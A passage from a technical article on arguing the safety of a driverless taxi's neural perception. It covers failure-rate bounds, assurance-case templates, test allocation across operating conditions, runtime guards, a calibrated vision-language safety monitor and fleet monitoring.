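overall failure rate ≤ (share of encounters in tested conditions × highest failure rate there) + (share in untested conditions × share of failures the monitor misses)

The last term cautiously assumes that, without the monitor, the taxi would fail in every untested encounter. If tested conditions make up 99.95% of encounters, the tests limit the failure rate there to 0.003%, and the monitor catches 90% of failures elsewhere, the total is

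0.9995 × 0.00003 + 0.0005 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00008

This total is below the target of 0.0001, but more than half of it comes from the untested conditions, which make up one encounter in 2,000. If those conditions are three times as common as the manufacturer thinks, the total rises to 0.00018. If the monitor catches only half of the failures, it rises to 0.00028. In either case, more tests of the covered conditions wouldn't bring the total below the target, because the contribution from the untested conditions alone exceeds it.

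### What the published templates require of tests

Salay and colleagues criticised the claim that a network "correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images". The claim comes from the Adelard templates, which also require that the traffic lights in the data be representative of those on the road and that retraining the network for this task has not made it worse. Bloomfield and colleagues add that results on a general public data set are unlikely to support a claim about a particular application.

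Their list of defeaters for test evidence includes faulty test equipment, too little data, unrealistic simulation, missing critical situations, and metrics that don't measure safety. Each comes with possible remedies, such as injecting faults based on past incidents or using several simulators of different fidelity. As engineers answer each doubt, they add new claims and evidence to the case.

The method's weak point is deciding when a doubt is settled. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence from several doubts as a research topic, and in many cases they expect engineers to judge that a doubt is no longer significant. Two assessors could reach different judgments from the same evidence.

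Salay and colleagues offer a template that relies more on arithmetic. It sets a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and divides that limit among hazards. For each hazard,

crash rate = (how often the situation arises) × (how often perception makes a dangerous series of errors in it) × (how often such a series ends in a crash)

Engineers then split the middle term by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded streets. Each hazard needs its own representative test set in each condition, large enough to give a useful confidence limit. Only errors relevant to the hazard count, so missing a cyclist on the far pavement doesn't matter when the car is braking for a stopped vehicle ahead.

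The template also reserves part of the limit for hazards that nobody listed. NHTSA's catalogue of pre-crash situations covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so Salay and colleagues suggest the other 0.6% as a possible basis for the reserve. This assumes automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, which is doubtful because a detector can miss a pedestrian in plain view.

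### How 67 images came to dominate a crash estimate

Salay and colleagues analyzed one hazard, a stopped car ahead, for a lidar detector. In their system, the tracker drops a car after nine missed frames in a row, and if braking then stops for another five frames, it can lead to a collision. A dangerous series is therefore at least 14 misses in a row during an approach of up to 55 frames.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
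|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that rate, 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on 14 or more misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but those scenes contribute almost 90% of the total because the team had so few images of them. If 1,479 crowded frames had given the same 4.5% miss rate, the total would have been almost nine times lower. The team can therefore use the calculation to decide which images to collect next, which they could not do with an overall accuracy figure.

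The total is an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ crashes per approach. The team cautiously assumes a junction every 500 m with a stopped car at each one, so this limit allows one crash in about 126 hours of driving. The actual rate could be lower, but the limit is far too high for a driverless car.

The calculated limit may also be too low, because the calculation treats misses in successive frames as independent, which Salay and colleagues acknowledge is wrong for unusual cars. If the detector misses one stopped car in 1,000 in frame after frame, the rate of dangerous series is at least 10⁻³, ten times the calculated limit. Unusual vehicles therefore need a separate test set and formula.

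### Where to divide finely and when to stop

A grid should be finest where a small difference determines whether someone gets hurt. Using the braking figures in the EU regulation, a car at 50 km/h needs about 20 m to stop. The 10–30 m band in the ten-factor description therefore includes both pedestrians the car can avoid and pedestrians it can't. It would be sensible to split that band into 5 m steps, while the band beyond 80 m can stay as it is.

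Wiesbrock proposes dividing cells until each is so uniform that the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout. He concedes that teams can hardly achieve this systematically, but they can check individual cells. If a detector misses 3 of 500 pedestrians in front of dark walls and 15 of 500 in front of light walls, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the background should become a factor.

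Testing should use a higher *t* for factors known to interact than for the rest. For the taxi, these might be lighting, clothing, distance and occlusion, which have 4⁴ = 256 combinations. A set of 256 tests can include all of these combinations and also cover every pair of values across the eleven factors. Pairwise coverage alone would take at most 106 tests, while four-way coverage of all eleven factors would mean covering 84,480 combinations.

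The rate at which new kinds of failure appear is a guide to when testing can stop. A standard estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests)

If 20,000 random tests reveal twelve kinds of failure, four of them only once, the estimated chance that another test reveals a new kind is 4/20,000, or one in 5,000. The team could fix the known failures and then require 30,000 further tests without a new kind. Meeting that requirement would, by the rule of three, put the rate of new kinds below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

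Like the stopping rule for generated video, this one depends on how engineers sort failures into kinds and on what the simulator can show. A workable rule for the taxi therefore has three parts:

- every required combination has valid tests;
- the limit on the failure rate in each combination meets a target based on the possible harm;
- a fixed number of further tests has revealed no new kind of failure.

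The team should set these numbers before testing begins, or it could keep going until a lucky run meets them.

### Should likely conditions get more tests?

Wiesbrock's case for representative tests implies that they should. The difficulty is knowing the probability of every combination in a large ODD, and his September 2026 paper proposes a way to model it:

1. Experts describe the ODD as a set of objects and properties, and divide each property into classes.
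2. They give each property its own distribution, for example from weather records.
3. They describe dependencies with simple functions, such as "faster railway lines have gentler curves", and choose how strictly each one holds.
4. An algorithm calculates probabilities for the combinations that fit these descriptions.
5. The tester draws test cases at random from the result and turns them into simulated scenes.

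This saves people from filling in a probability for every combination and lets them update the model when one distribution changes. Wiesbrock demonstrates it on a railway with weather, curved tracks, signals, stations and cars on crossing roads. The demonstration produces plausible scenes, but the paper reports no results for a system tested on them. Several of the distributions are uniform for simplicity. Wiesbrock cites experiments from 2024 in which even rough statistical models worked better than combinatorial selection, and plans a detailed comparison on a real AI system.

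The model also gives the tester a sample size. If *p*₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* the rate the team expects, the number of tests is

*n* ≥ (*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. With both risks at 5%, each is 1.645. A team that expects to do twice as well as required needs about 3,130 tests for a limit of 1% and about 315,000 for a limit of 0.01%. The latter is roughly ten times the number of clean tests that the rule of three requires, because this plan leaves room for some failures.

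Another of Wiesbrock's formulas multiplies the required number of tests by the observed failure rate. It doesn't work for a very good system, because after a run without failures the result is zero tests.

Advocates of strict completeness object that weighting by likelihood leaves rare conditions almost untested and depends on exposure estimates that may be wrong. The table shows the consequences when a team divides 10,000 tests between pedestrians in ordinary clothing and pedestrians in reflective strips, who it believes make up 0.1% of all pedestrians. The last three columns give upper limits on the failure rate, assuming no test fails. The overall limits add up the limits for the two groups.

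| Division of tests | Ordinary | Strips | Limit for strips | Overall limit | Overall limit if strips are really 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By likelihood | 9,990 | 10 | 26% | 0.056% | 2.6% |
| By square root of likelihood | 9,693 | 307 | 0.97% | 0.032% | 0.12% |
| Equally | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

If the 0.1% estimate is right, a tester who weights by likelihood can pool all the tests and get an overall limit of 0.03%, the best in the table. But the failure rate for road workers could still be as high as 26%, and the 0.03% limit doesn't hold if the taxi's route passes a large building site. Equal division doesn't depend on the estimate, but it uses half of the tests on 0.1% of pedestrians.

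With *n* tests in a group, the limit for that group is about 3/*n*. The square-root rule makes *n* proportional to the square root of the group's likelihood, which minimizes the sum of the limits weighted by likelihood. This hardly changes the overall limit and cuts the limit for road workers from 26% to about 1%. Engineers can include severity by multiplying each group's likelihood by the expected harm of a failure before taking the square root. If a failure involving road workers were a hundred times as harmful as any other, that group would get about 2,400 of the tests.

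Wiesbrock himself gives an example that supports a minimum for each group. A railway detector must miss no more than one person in 10⁸. It misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at 2 × 10⁻⁸, so with equal numbers of each, the average roughly meets the requirement even though the second rate is 200 times the first. He proposes setting the target for each group separately and sampling the other conditions in realistic proportions within each group. The same reasoning applies to road workers, children and wheelchair users.

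Teams can also reweight the results of older, badly balanced tests to match the ODD, but Wiesbrock notes that this changes the uncertainty. If ten tests represent a tenth of all driving, one failure among them raises the overall failure rate by one percentage point.

### Keeping the remainder small

A manufacturer can also narrow the ODD. If the taxi may not drive at night on roads without street lamps, a quarter of the cells disappear. But the Honda in the IIHS tests didn't slow for reflective strips even with added lighting, so this restriction would not fix that problem.

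ODD restrictions work only if the vehicle can detect when it is about to break them. A map can show which roads have lamps, but the vehicle needs a light sensor to detect that the lamps are off tonight. The ODD can exclude rain because a rain sensor can measure it, but it can't exclude clothing that the detector can't handle, because no sensor measures that.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of guard, or monitor, that check a learned component while it runs:

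- An environment guard checks whether the surroundings differ from those the system was trained for.
- A health guard changes the input slightly and checks whether the network's answer stays the same.
- A behaviour guard checks whether the outputs stay within a permitted range.

When a guard raises an alarm, the vehicle can slow down, correct its course or stop. A health guard cannot replace an environment guard, because a network can give the same wrong answer to every slightly altered version of an unfamiliar image. Guards also have their own defeaters, since one that reacts too often may cause dangerous stops, and one that uses the same camera as the detector may fail at the same moment. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving guards different input data and a separate computer.

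### A monitor with a 90% target

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a planned path is safe before the car follows it. A vision-language model receives a front camera image with the path drawn on it and classifies the path as safe or unsafe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision in the CARLA simulator.

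The team left both models unchanged and added a calibration step based on conformal prediction. A small classifier uses the model's internal state to score how dangerous each path looks. The simplest version of the method would sort the 856 held-out unsafe frames by score and choose a threshold that catches 772 of them, slightly over 90%. The full version also adjusts the threshold to the scene by giving more weight to similar frames.

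| Model | Alarms on unsafe frames, raw | Alarms on unsafe frames, calibrated | Alarms on safe frames, raw | Alarms on safe frames, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4.6% | 89.6% | 0.3% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 39.1% | 88.4% | 1.9% | 44.5% |

Two models that had missed most unsafe paths caught almost nine in ten after calibration, but they also raised alarms on about half of the safe frames. In the test data, 16% of frames were unsafe. If only one planned path in 10,000 were unsafe on the road, the calibrated Qwen model would raise about 5,800 false alarms for every correct one. A taxi that braked at every alarm would hardly move, so an alarm could only trigger a milder response, such as a second check.

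The 90% guarantee assumes that new unsafe frames are exchangeable with the unsafe calibration frames, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their data break this assumption, because neighbouring video frames are correlated and the test scenarios differ from the calibration scenarios. Both results are within the range around 90% that chance would produce, but that range also assumes exchangeable frames. The study's 40,455 frames came from 90 drives in 30 scenarios, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent frames would.

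This matters for the taxi's safety argument, which relied on a monitor to catch 90% of failures in untested conditions. New frames are least likely to resemble the calibration data in those conditions. The manufacturer would need to measure the share of failures the monitor catches in conditions deliberately left out of its calibration, and use the lowest share in the sum.

### Feeding new conditions back

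Monitoring cars in service can correct two of the argument's weakest inputs, the list of factors and the exposure estimates. The taxi's manufacturer assumed that untested conditions make up 0.05% of encounters. If so, about 50 encounters in a random sample of 100,000 from the fleet should involve them. If reviewers find 150, the argument fails until the manufacturer tests some of these conditions or restricts the ODD.

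When a taxi brakes late for someone with an umbrella, engineers can add umbrellas to the list of factors. The coverage percentage will then fall, a sign that the process is working. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car may pass close by and record nothing unusual. The manufacturer needs a way to find these misses that doesn't depend on the detector, such as another sensor, complaints from the public, or people who review a random sample of the video. A larger network could also search the recordings, though it may miss the same pedestrians.

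The European research project SUNRISE includes such monitoring in a framework that also covers creating, selecting and evaluating test scenarios. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews six kinds of metric for this framework. The last column applies them to the taxi.

| Metric | What it measures | Use in the taxi's argument |
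|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a scenario's description contains all necessary information | Finds tests with no record of clothing or lighting |
| Coverage | How fully a set of scenarios addresses the ODD | Finds untested combinations |
| Criticality | The risk in a scenario, for example from the time to collision | Directs tests towards near-collisions |
| Diversity | How much scenarios differ | Finds near-copies of the same test |
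| Exposure | How likely the vehicle is to meet a scenario | Provides the weights |
| Complexity | How hard a scenario is for a driver or system | Shows whether the taxi passed only easy tests |

"Completeness" here refers to the description of each scenario, whereas EASA uses it to mean that the data sufficiently cover the whole ODD. A manufacturer who reports "complete scenarios" may therefore have tested very few conditions. A description can also follow the required file format but be physically impossible, for example if two cars drive through each other.

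De Gelder and colleagues note that the information a description needs depends on the system. The colour of the car ahead, for instance, belongs in the description only if it affects the system's response. With a neural network, engineers often don't learn which details matter until a failure occurs, so they should record more details than they expect to need.

### Can test results apply to untested situations?

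*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes the more basic objection that present test methods lack a sound basis for generalising from tested situations to untested ones. If that is right, passing a set of tests does not show how the car will behave in other situations.

A defender can answer that random sampling supports an estimate of the overall failure rate, even if nobody understands the network, as long as the software stays the same. Within a cell, the defender can split the tests in several ways and compare failure rates to look for hidden differences. Each split that reveals no difference makes it more reasonable to treat the tests as representative of the cell, though a difference nobody thought to look for could remain.

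Neither answer covers a condition that is missing from both the tests and the sample. For a pedestrian in clothing that no test included, the defender has to rely on a safeguard that doesn't depend on the camera network, such as a radar that triggers the brakes for any obstacle in the car's path. That safeguard must be supported by its own tests.
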